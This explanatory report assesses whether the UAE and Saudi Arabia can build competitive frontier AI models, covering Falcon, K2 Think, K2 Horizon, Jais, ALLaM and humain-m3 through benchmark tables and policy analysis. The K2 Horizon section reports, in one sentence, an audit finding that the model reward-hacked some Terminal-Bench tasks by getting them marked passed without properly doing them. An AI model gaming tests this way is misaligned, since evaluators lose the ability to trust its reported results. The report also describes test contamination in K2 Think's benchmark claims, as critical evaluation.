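# Can the UAE and Saudi Arabia build competitive frontier AI models of their own?

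## What counts as a frontier model, and as a country's own

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia fund national AI models, which are large language models (the type of system behind chatbots and coding agents) that state-backed institutions release under their own names. The builders call some of these models frontier-class, meaning as good as the best in the world. Sceptics say both countries lack the researchers, Arabic text and computing power to build such models, and mainly buy or adapt what American and Chinese companies have built. The dispute depends on how "frontier" and "own" are defined, and both sides use these words loosely.

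### What "frontier" measures

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available anywhere at a given date. The date matters because the best models improve every few months, so a model that doesn't improve stops qualifying.

Test scores are one way to judge how close a model is to the frontier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, whose scores are comparable only within one version of the index. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on version 4.1.1 as of 1 September 2026, and open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, held the next four. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the research group Epoch AI estimates about four. "Near the frontier" can therefore mean a few months behind the best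 closed models. Any government can download a near-frontier model that someone else made, which makes it harder to tell who has built what.

The other yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. The standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more operations while the training procedure calculates how to correct the model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation includes only those active parameters.

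A.X K1, a South Korean national model from December 2025, shows how much this matters. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a catalogue of state-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, lists it with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and about 10 trillion training tokens. That gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give nearly sixteen times as much. The figure based on active parameters is about a fifth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, settled by negotiators in 2023, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

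Compute measures effort, though, and a well-run project can get more out of the same number of operations than a badly run one. When a model is built on somebody else's base model, the compute used for the base model has to be counted separately from the compute used for the added training, and only the added training counts as the new owner's.

### Four grades of "own"

Sovereign AI, in the strict sense, is AI that a state can run, change and keep using without another state's or company's consent. Few projects meet that standard at every layer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers lack a language for "partial sovereignty" even though that is how countries actually build. For the Gulf, four grades cover the ground:

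- trained from scratch at home, like Abu Dhabi's Falcon
- built at home by post-training a foreign base model (later, usually smaller, training that adapts it), like the first K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university made from Alibaba's Qwen
- commissioned from a foreign company, like the Saudi model humain-m3, which TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) describes as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax", a Chinese lab
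- bought as a service, like the $3.54 billion government cloud that the American company Oracle operates in Abu Dhabi

The method note for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) uses a similar set of labels. A project that trains new base weights is "trained from scratch". Projects that make lesser changes get labels such as "continued pretraining + fine-tuned" or "fine-tuned", and a model with no disclosed changes is "deployed". These labels describe what was done to the weights, not who did it. Extra Arabic training would get the same label whether Saudi engineers did it in Riyadh or MiniMax's engineers did it in China, and only a separate list of partners would show the difference.

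Press coverage also makes it unclear whether a model is a country's own. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026), a Chinese account of the humain-m3 launch, says HUMAIN built the model on MiniMax's open base. But the headline of HUMAIN's release (2026) calls it "a Frontier Arabic Language Model Developed by MiniMax".

A government that has a model's weights on its own machines can keep using the model no matter who trained it. CNAS finds that most governments now define sovereignty in models roughly this way, as the ability to run, modify and govern one domestically. A country that trains a model from scratch also gains a team that can train another. A country that rents a model as a service gets neither that control nor the team, although the model may well be the best in the world.

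### The builders and their reasons

Five institutions account for the models in dispute.

- The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi government's applied research centre, makes Falcon, which it first released in 2023.
- G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its unit Inception makes the Arabic-English model Jais.
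- The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, builds the K2 models through its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM).
- The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the agency in charge of the kingdom's AI strategy, began the Arabic model ALLaM.
- HUMAIN, which the Saudi Public Investment Fund set up and owns, has sold data centres, cloud services and models since May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it.

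Emirati officials have long argued that the country must do more than buy AI from others. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said in 2019 that whoever leads the AI race "will lead the future". *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) treats the remark as a summary of government thinking. Ray O Johnson, TII's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi wants research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, told Alomar in *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language* that sovereignty means "visibility into and ownership over the entire stack", from data and infrastructure to training and deployment.

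Hacid's definition rules out Falcon because the stack includes infrastructure, and CNAS finds it hard to envision any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Hacid's second reason is more convincing. Building Falcon gave the UAE hands-on experience of making a high-performing model from the ground up, which buying a model would not have done. Hacid also told Alomar that the priority is real-world use, and that a model which does well in a lab but cannot go into service "does not serve its purpose". By that standard, a national model could succeed without being at the frontier.

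G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, makes a different case. When the group joined an alliance started by Nvidia, Xiao said, "Frontier open models are essential" (Combs, July 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). That is an argument for having such models available, and it would hold even if they were all built in the United States or China.

By October Xiao was describing AI services as a possible export industry for the UAE. The main project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Xiao suggested that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes notes that this figure is potential reach, that no method for it has been published, and that G42's announcement includes no overseas customers or revenue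 forecast.

In the one concrete deal of this kind, G42, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras agreed in February 2026 to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with Emirati money, under Indian data rules. G42 wants to build, own and operate a network of such facilities for national governments, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places the Gulf states beside China and India as suppliers expanding what they offer to the Global South.

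Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions. HUMAIN routinely describes itself as a company "delivering full-stack artificial intelligence capabilities globally", but it has moved quickly from building models to buying them. In September 2025 Alomar introduced HUMAIN Chat as the kingdom's first home-grown Arabic model. A year later HUMAIN launched the model it had commissioned from MiniMax.

Hosting and exporting are sensible businesses for countries with capital, land and energy, and neither requires a domestic frontier model. A customer in Nairobi or Delhi who rents capacity from G42 can run an American or Chinese model on it. The Gulf could therefore profit greatly from AI even if the sceptics are right that it can't build competitive frontier models of its own.

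### The lesson of June 2026

The usual argument for a country building its own model is that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, can cut off its access. The US did this on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models; they returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). One of them, Fable 5, had been out for only a few days. Wallstreetcn treats the episode as a warning that, for every country that uses AI over a remote connection, access can change at short notice with the policy of the model's home country.

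The warning is fair, but the June episode is a much stronger reason to hold a copy of a capable model than to spend years learning to make one. Weights already on a server in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would have kept working through those nineteen days, whoever had trained them. Wallstreetcn itself concludes that governments should look for open-weight bases, especially Chinese ones, though this is a convenient conclusion because the article is largely about the overseas market for Chinese models.

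Training a model at home would not fully protect either Gulf state from US export controls. Washington acted through these controls, which also govern the advanced chips that both states import. A country could keep using its home-trained model under a ban on foreign models, but a ban on chips might prevent it from training a successor.

A national model kept as insurance can be well short of the frontier, because a ministry that loses its best tool for three weeks needs an adequate fallback. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives a Swiss example of a weaker model being good enough. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the model is below frontier level. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and the resulting translator beats Meta's Llama Scout at the task.

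A related worry is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about the Act even among US allies. One of the stated attractions of Abu Dhabi's Oracle-run cloud is that sensitive government data stays in the emirate, but the Act applies to the company wherever its servers are. According to a Stanford report summarised in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), buyers of such products gain control over location and jurisdiction, but the underlying technology stays in American hands. Given the CLOUD Act, their control over jurisdiction looks partial.

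### What the rankings rank

Two indexes from 2026 place the UAE at or near the top in sovereign AI, but neither is a ranking of models.

The CNAS index, which counts projects and money, covers 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries as of June 2026 and deliberately leaves out the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs material government support, a stated sovereign aim and real investment in computing, models or data. The minimum is set low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data where the budget is public. CNAS excludes contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf AI access, but it includes computing run by a foreign vendor if the machines are in the country, which is why Abu Dhabi's Oracle cloud qualifies.

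The UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment. CNAS warns that these sums mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. The UAE's high ranking is good evidence of how much it intends to spend. If its projects follow the general pattern, most of that money would go to buildings and chips, since 59 percent of all tracked projects are infrastructure and 32 percent are models.

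Counterpoint Research, a technology market research firm, comes closer to the question by ranking countries on how mature they are at building and controlling their own language models, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* explains. Einstein (2026), in *Middle East Leads Sovereign AI LLM Race in H1 2026*, put the UAE first because of TII's Falcon H1. On this measure, a country with a home-trained model and a state institute behind it scores well above one that adapts Llama, even if the adapted Llama is the better model. The magazine's region-by-region account cites no test scores and has no American or Chinese developer among the leaders, so the comparison leaves out the companies that define the frontier. The ranking places the UAE ahead of France, the home of Mistral. But by CNAS's count, Mistral's models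 are among those that other governments most often choose as a base for their own projects, and Falcon is not among the leading families.

A country can adopt AI widely without building a frontier model or any model of its own. In April 2026 the UAE government set a goal of running half of its sectors, services and operations with AI agents within two years, which it could meet entirely with models from OpenAI.

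### How analysts rate the prospects

The most favourable recent assessment comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In it, Ray and colleagues score countries out of 25 on strategic vision, governance, human capital, innovation and industrial capacity. The UAE gets 17.5, which makes it an "advanced" AI power, one band below "frontier". Here, "frontier" is a grade for a whole country, based on indicators such as AI skills, research intensity and regulatory quality.

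Their reasons are long planning horizons, a fast-moving government, and sovereign money for large projects. They also point out that the UAE ranked fourteenth in 2025 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and fifth on Stanford's overall measure of national AI activity. According to the same brief, the UAE ranks twenty-second of twenty-four countries on AI talent concentration and still relies on expatriates, and Iran threatened its AI infrastructure during the war that began in February 2026. Google, which runs training programmes with the UAE government, supported the work.

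Joshi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, is less optimistic. The UAE has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, but its sovereign ambitions "have yet to fully take off", which Joshi attributes mostly to politics. The UAE first tried to draw on both American and Chinese expertise, but that plan failed in 2023 when the Biden administration imposed export restrictions over the country's ties to Chinese firms. The UAE then turned to American partners, which replaced one dependence with another and brought Emirati security standards into line with Washington's.

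Joshi does see something in return. By hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies, the UAE has gained bargaining power and more reliable access to frontier systems, an arrangement that Joshi calls "managed interdependence". This is praise for good terms of access, and on the narrower question of building a frontier model it concedes the sceptics' point. (Joshi also credits Falcon to G42, which has nothing to do with making it.)

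CNAS argues that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to develop competitive frontier models, and that the national models governments train from scratch all "lag far behind the frontier". As evidence, it cites their size. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. But parameter counts are a rough guide at best, particularly here, because Kimi K3's total may include many inactive parameters. TII and MBZUAI also base much of their case on the claim that their small models match far larger ones.

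## How the UAE's Falcon and K2 models tested against their claims

In its first serious attempt, the UAE tried to compete with full-size models rather than small ones, and in 2023 this went rather well.

### Falcon, from 180 billion parameters to 7 billion

TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, after training it on about a trillion tokens, and it immediately ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, averaged scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. It covered only models with downloadable weights, so it excluded OpenAI's GPT-4, released two months earlier. A scoring problem also helped Falcon. The leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a much lower score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, than Meta had published. When Hugging Face rescored the models, LLaMA beat Falcon 40B on that test.

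Falcon 180B followed in September 2023, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It led the same leaderboard with an average of 68.7, against 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had well under half as many parameters. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), TII's Almazrouei and colleagues called it one of the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. But Falcon 180B got about 70 percent on MMLU, roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, while GPT-4 got 86 percent. So it was not a frontier model, but it was arguably the best model anyone could download at the time, and a state institute had trained it from scratch. None of the K2 models has ranked as high among downloadable models.

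TII then turned to small models. Falcon-H1, from May 2025, comes in sizes from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. It combines the attention mechanism of ordinary language models, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, with a cheaper mechanism that carries forward a running summary of the text. TII said the 34B version matched or beat models of about 70 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2026 it released Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model that it said could match rivals two to seven times its size. (TII also makes an Arabic version of Falcon-H1.)

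Developers who call a 7-billion-parameter model "frontier-level" mean that it performs about as well as the best models of its size. TII reported that Falcon H1R 7B scored 88.1 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. That is remarkable for a model that can run on a laptop, and only a few points below the 92 to 95 percent that OpenAI's best models had scored in 2025. But contest problems suit small models unusually well, because they require long chains of reasoning but little stored knowledge. A model that nearly matches the leaders at school mathematics can be far behind them at law, software or medicine, and K2 Think, Abu Dhabi's most heavily publicised small model, had this problem.

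### K2 Think and the help it had

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025. The university said the 32-billion-parameter model performed about as well as much larger OpenAI and DeepSeek models on mathematical and scientific tests (The National, *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI*, 2025). In the technical paper, *K2-Think* (2025), Cheng, Fan and colleagues claimed "frontier performance" and first place among open models in mathematics.

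The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with no special training in reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on a public collection of worked solutions, which taught it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This took it to about 79 percent on AIME 2024 and 72 percent on AIME 2025, and most of the gain came before it had seen half the data. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can check, which raised the scores to 86.3 and 77.7 percent. Most of the overall improvement came from the public worked solutions. The team found that the same reinforcement learning improved the original Qwen base far more (by nearly 40 percent on AIME 2024, against 5 percent for the fine-tuned model), but the resulting model was still much weaker.

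The remaining gains came from extra steps the system took when answering questions. A separate language model picked out the key concepts in each question and wrote a short plan, which the system added to the question. K2 Think then produced three answers, and an outside model selected one by comparing them in pairs. Choosing among three answers accounted for most of the improvement at this stage, while planning alone slightly lowered the AIME 2024 score. The system ran on Cerebras chips at about 2,000 tokens a second, fast enough to finish a 32,000-token answer in about 16 seconds.

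Within days, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich published a critique, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). The lab found that K2 Think's training data contained at least 87 of the 173 problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest of the four mathematics tests, and about 22 percent of the samples in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Such contamination inflates scores because a model can partly recall an answer instead of working it out. The lab also objected that K2 Think had help from an external model whose identity and size were not disclosed, while its rivals had no such help, and that K2 Think's developers had run some rivals below their best settings, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS at medium instead of high reasoning effort.

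The paper's own figures allow a comparison without the outside help. The weighted average counts every question equally, as the paper does. The average for the model alone is calculated from the four scores above it.

| Test (percent correct) | K2 Think, full system | K2 Think, model alone | Nemotron 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.83 | 86.26 | 87.09 | 89.58 | 91.87 |
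| AIME 2025 | 81.24 | 77.72 | 82.71 | 84.59 | 82.49 |
| HMMT 2025 | 73.75 | 66.46 | 67.29 | 81.88 | 83.54 |
| Omni-MATH-HARD | 60.73 | 56.74 | 58.88 | 57.76 | 53.22 |
| Weighted average | 67.99 | 63.6 | 65.78 | 67.20 | 64.43 |

Without help, K2 Think drops from first to fourth among the open models that Cheng and colleagues tested. It scores below Nemotron 32B on all four tests. This is the most telling comparison, because Nvidia made Nemotron from the same Alibaba model family at the same size. MBZUAI's post-training was competent, but Nvidia's earlier post-training was slightly better.

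Even the full system ranked first only because of the contaminated test. Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 of the 263 questions, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the average. On the other three tests, the full K2 Think system averages 81.9, behind GPT-OSS 120B at 85.4 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 86.0. Nobody knows how many points the overlap added, and rival models may also have been trained on some of the same problems. But because half of the test's questions were in the training data, its results can't support a claim to lead the world's open models.

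The claim was weak from the start outside mathematics. K2 Think scored 9.95 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 28.63. On graduate-level science questions, it tied with DeepSeek's older R1 model at 71 percent, 15 points behind GPT-5. According to the paper's text, K2 Think easily beat the smaller GPT-OSS 20B in programming, 63.97 to 42.20, but the paper's results table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.22, which means K2 Think lost by about 9 points. The 42.20 is a Qwen model's score.

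### K2-V2: replacing the Chinese base

MBZUAI next addressed the objection that K2 Think was really a Chinese model with Emirati additions. In December 2025, IFM released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter base model it had trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. K2 Think V2, a reasoning system built on that model, followed in January 2026. The announcement, carried in Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*, calls the system "fully sovereign" and the first of its line to be open at every stage from training data to evaluation.

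The institute's claim of ownership is much stronger here than for the first K2 Think, because it no longer depends on Alibaba continuing to publish weights. Opening the whole process also lets outsiders search the training data for test questions, which is useful after the SRI Lab episode.

MBZUAI's claims about K2-V2's capability were fairly modest. It called K2-V2 the strongest fully open model and said that it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and came close to Qwen3-235B. Few models are fully open, because most leading open-weight developers don't release their data, and Qwen2.5-72B was already 15 months old. The announcement of K2 Think V2 nevertheless described the base as "frontier-class". Artificial Analysis later gave K2-V2's generation the equivalent of 17 points on a version of its Intelligence Index where the leader had 66. That figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B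 Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), which reproduces the firm's post on the next model, K2 Horizon, and its 30-point gain over its predecessor.

### K2 Horizon against its rivals

K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, is the UAE's best claim so far to a competitive model of its own. The largest version is a mixture of experts with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. IFM trained it on about 20 trillion tokens. It can take in about 512,000 tokens at once, and anyone may use the weights commercially. IFM also released five smaller models with it, the smallest for watches and glasses.

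In its model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM claims "frontier-class agentic performance", meaning skill at multi-step work with software tools. The card compares the model with four open-weight rivals and three closed ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). None of these closed models was its maker's best at the time. The table below takes most of its figures from the card and adds Claude Fable 5.1, the leading model that week, as tested by Artificial Analysis (2026).

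| Test | K2 Horizon | MiniMax-M3 | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, rating) | 1,441 | 1,380 | 1,498 | 1,503 | 1,584 | 1,853 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work, %) | 70.2 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 91.4 |
| 𝜏³-Banking (customer service with tools, %) | 34.0 | 15.3 | 34.6 | 28.7 | 37.3 | – |
| SciCode (scientific programming, %) | 42.7 | 45.4 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
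| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 32.0 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 59.1 |
| CritPt (research-level physics, %) | 8.6 | 3.7 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 16.9 | – |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (factual recall, %) | 23.0 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 67.2 |

K2 Horizon is strongest at tool use. It beats both GPT-5.6 models on the banking test, and it scores 67.7 on MCPMark, another tool-use test, against 65.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. It is weak in knowledge and science. On CritPt it more than doubles MiniMax-M3's score, but GLM 5.2 and the closed models on the card score two to nearly three times as high as K2 Horizon. On Humanity's Last Exam it scores well below every other model on the card except Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

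K2 Horizon is also weak at factual recall, answering only 23 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. But when it doesn't get a question right, it has usually declined to answer. It avoids a wrong answer in about 75 percent of those cases, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. A government office may find a model that often gives no answer easier to work with than one that is often wrong.

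The card also says that K2 Horizon matches or beats open models up to 2.6 times its size on agentic tests. The model 2.6 times its size is Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and K2 Horizon beats it on 13 of the 18 tests listed. But GLM 5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.AI, is twice K2 Horizon's size and beats it on 14 of the 17 tests where both have scores.

MiniMax-M3 is the most relevant rival for the Gulf, because the Saudi model that HUMAIN commissioned builds on it. Like K2 Horizon, M3 has 23 billion active parameters, though its total is slightly larger. K2 Horizon does better in 10 of the 18 comparisons and M3 in eight, so the UAE's home-trained model is about as good as the Chinese model Saudi Arabia chose to build on.

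An audit for reward hacking, in which a model gets a task marked as passed without properly doing it, lowered K2 Horizon's Terminal-Bench score from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. The difference is equivalent to about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. K2 Horizon would still be just ahead of MiniMax-M3 if M3's score needs no similar correction.

MBZUAI was premature in announcing K2 Horizon as "the largest fully open model release in AI history". At launch, IFM had released only the final version of the 375B model and promised the training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints for later. Until those appear, the model is open-weight like its Chinese rivals, and outsiders cannot run the kind of contamination check that the SRI Lab ran on K2 Think.

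MBZUAI also promised "top-tier performance in every size class", but the 32B model falls well short of that. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* gives the model's Terminal-Bench score as 36.6 percent, against 79.8 for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B. On the banking test, the K2 model scores 22.5 and Qwen 48.0. The label "Stage1" on the 32B model suggests that its training was not finished, so a later version may do better. But Qwen3.8-27B also outscores the 375-billion-parameter flagship on both tests.

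### 47 points, then 31

Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 47 points on its index on release day. By late October, the Spanish version of its page on the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, showed 31. The score fell because the firm had made its index harder.

The score of 47 comes from version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 6 August and replaced with version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after K2 Horizon came out. Version 4.2 added long office projects and dense professional documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train towards, to 40 percent. Version 4.3, released later that month, introduced a harder version of Terminal-Bench.

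The score of 31 almost certainly belongs to version 4.3.2. The October page lists tests that Artificial Analysis dropped from the index in version 5.0. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, also recorded 4.3.2 as the published version on 24 October, one day before the copy of the page that shows 31 was made. The nearest available scores for the leading models are those Artificial Analysis reported when it launched version 4.3. Version 4.3.2 changed how two of the tests calculate their ratings, so the comparison in the second column below is close but not exact.

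| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 |
| K2 Horizon | 47 | 31 (version 4.3.2) |

K2 Horizon lost 16 points, near the top of the 12-to-17-point range for the other models in the table. It trailed the leader by 19 points on the older version and by about 22 on the newer one, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had caught up with Fable 5.1. K2 Horizon is clearly behind the frontier models on both versions.

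K2 Horizon was not near the front of the open-weight models either. Willison (2026) published *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* on 17 August, when version 4.1.1 of the index was in use. So more than two weeks before K2 Horizon's release, anyone could download a Chinese model that scored five points higher with less than a tenth as many total parameters. This is awkward for the UAE, which has argued that it gets unusually good performance out of small models.

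K2 Horizon compares much better with American open-weight models. It scored 31, while the median for open-weight models of similar size is 18. On 15 October, Artificial Analysis described Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 26, as the leading American open-weight model. Judging by the date, that score should also come from version 4.3.2, which would put K2 Horizon five points ahead of the best American open-weight model. The top five open-weight models on version 4.3 all came from Chinese labs, and the lowest of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 36.

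## Arabic models, and whether data and talent are the limit

Gulf laboratories ought to do best in Arabic, but sceptics argue that even there they have too little training text and too few researchers. The region's Arabic models are a way to test both claims.

### How scarce Arabic text is

Data may be a limit because large models need trillions of tokens of text. That much English is easy to find, but Arabic makes up only a small share of the web, and good Arabic collections are "scarce, fragmented, and inconsistent", according to Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*. Much of the better text is in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents. People speak dialects that differ from the standard and from one another, and online they often mix in English or spell Arabic with Latin letters and numerals. Gulf laboratories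 therefore lack text, especially in the dialects their users speak.

*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) reports that SDAIA had about 4 trillion tokens of usable English text for the first Saudi models and 270 billion of natural Arabic, a ratio of about 15 to one. To get even that much Arabic, SDAIA ran its own web crawl and added books, news and transcripts of audio. It did not filter out near-duplicate documents because the filter removed too much text. It then doubled the Arabic total by machine-translating English books, web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

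Dialect text is much scarcer. *Jais 2* (2026), the paper on the Emirati model of the same name, reports 624 billion Arabic tokens, but its curated text in 17 dialects comes to only about 600 million, or about 0.1% as much. The general web text presumably contains some dialect too.

Even so, the Arabic token counts that developers report have grown. HUMAIN's *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* reports more than 500 billion for the Saudi model ALLaM 34B, and a HUMAIN announcement carried by GDN Online reports more than a trillion for humain-m3.

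| Model | Builder | Starting point | Arabic tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B, 13B and 70B (2024) | SDAIA | Meta's Llama 2 | 540 billion, half of them machine-translated |
| ALLaM 7B, second version (2024) | SDAIA | From scratch | The same collection |
| ALLaM 34B (2025) | SDAIA and HUMAIN | From scratch | More than 500 billion |
| Jais 2 8B and 70B (2025) | MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras | From scratch | 624 billion |
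| humain-m3 (2026) | MiniMax, for HUMAIN | MiniMax-M3 | More than 1 trillion |

These counts are only roughly comparable because each model splits text into tokens differently. Llama 2 often splits Arabic words into single letters, as Bari and colleagues point out, so a page produces many more tokens than it would with a vocabulary designed for Arabic. HUMAIN's figures for ALLaM 34B (380 billion words for 500 billion tokens) work out at about 1.3 tokens a word, which suggests little inflation. HUMAIN gives no word count for humain-m3 and doesn't state how much of the trillion tokens is repeated text. But it calls all of the text "Arabic-native", and even if much of it were repeated or the count were inflated, the total would still be well above the 270 billion tokens that SDAIA had two years earlier.

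### Jais, and how English improves Arabic

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sengupta, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first Jais model, which Inception and MBZUAI built with the chip company Cerebras. They trained it from scratch on English and a mixture of natural and translated Arabic. The same three organisations also trained Jais 2 from scratch. They used two clusters of 64 Cerebras machines each, which Cerebras had built with G42, and used Nvidia chips only for a final stage of reinforcement learning.

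By the standard formula, training the 70-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the figure for K2 Horizon. The model uses all its parameters for every token, and its developers trained it on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

The Jais 2 team ran dozens of small experiments to find the best mixture of languages, and the results weaken the argument that Arabic text is too scarce. The team wanted to use all its Arabic text, so it tested how much English to add. On a 6.7-billion-parameter model, 1.5 English tokens for each Arabic one gave better Arabic results than equal amounts. When the team raised the Arabic share from 28 to 80 percent for the last tenth of training on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Arabic accuracy rose only from 42.5 to 43.0 percent. Larger models may behave differently, but English text evidently makes up for some of the missing Arabic, because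 much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another.

SDAIA had reached a similar view. It trained a model from scratch on 4 trillion tokens of English before adding any Arabic, because small models that began with both languages sometimes learned both slowly. It also found that translated text made training more stable and helped the model keep its English.

The Jais 2 team also used translation in post-training. It fine-tuned the model on more than 20 million instructions with answers, translating good English sets where it had too few in Arabic. It then trained the model on more than 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Some pairs came from public collections, and the team made others by having an unnamed frontier model criticise Jais 2's answers and supply preferred ones. A state that wants to do without foreign models would have to replace that model too.

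The developers claim that Jais 2 leads the open models they tested, and on average it does. The percentage scores below come from the second Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a set of multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Jais 2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Falcon-H1 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (exam questions written in Arabic) | 80.3 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| MadinahQA (Arabic language and grammar) | 87.9 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
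| EXAMS (school examinations) | 63.9 | 67.2 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| MMLU-HT (general knowledge, translated from English) | 68.2 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Average of six tests | 79.4 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Jais 2 is far ahead on grammar and on questions originally written in Arabic. On general-knowledge questions translated from English, it scores lower than Alibaba's Qwen and Falcon-H1, which has half as many parameters. Its Arabic training seems to have improved its command of the language rather than broadened its knowledge.

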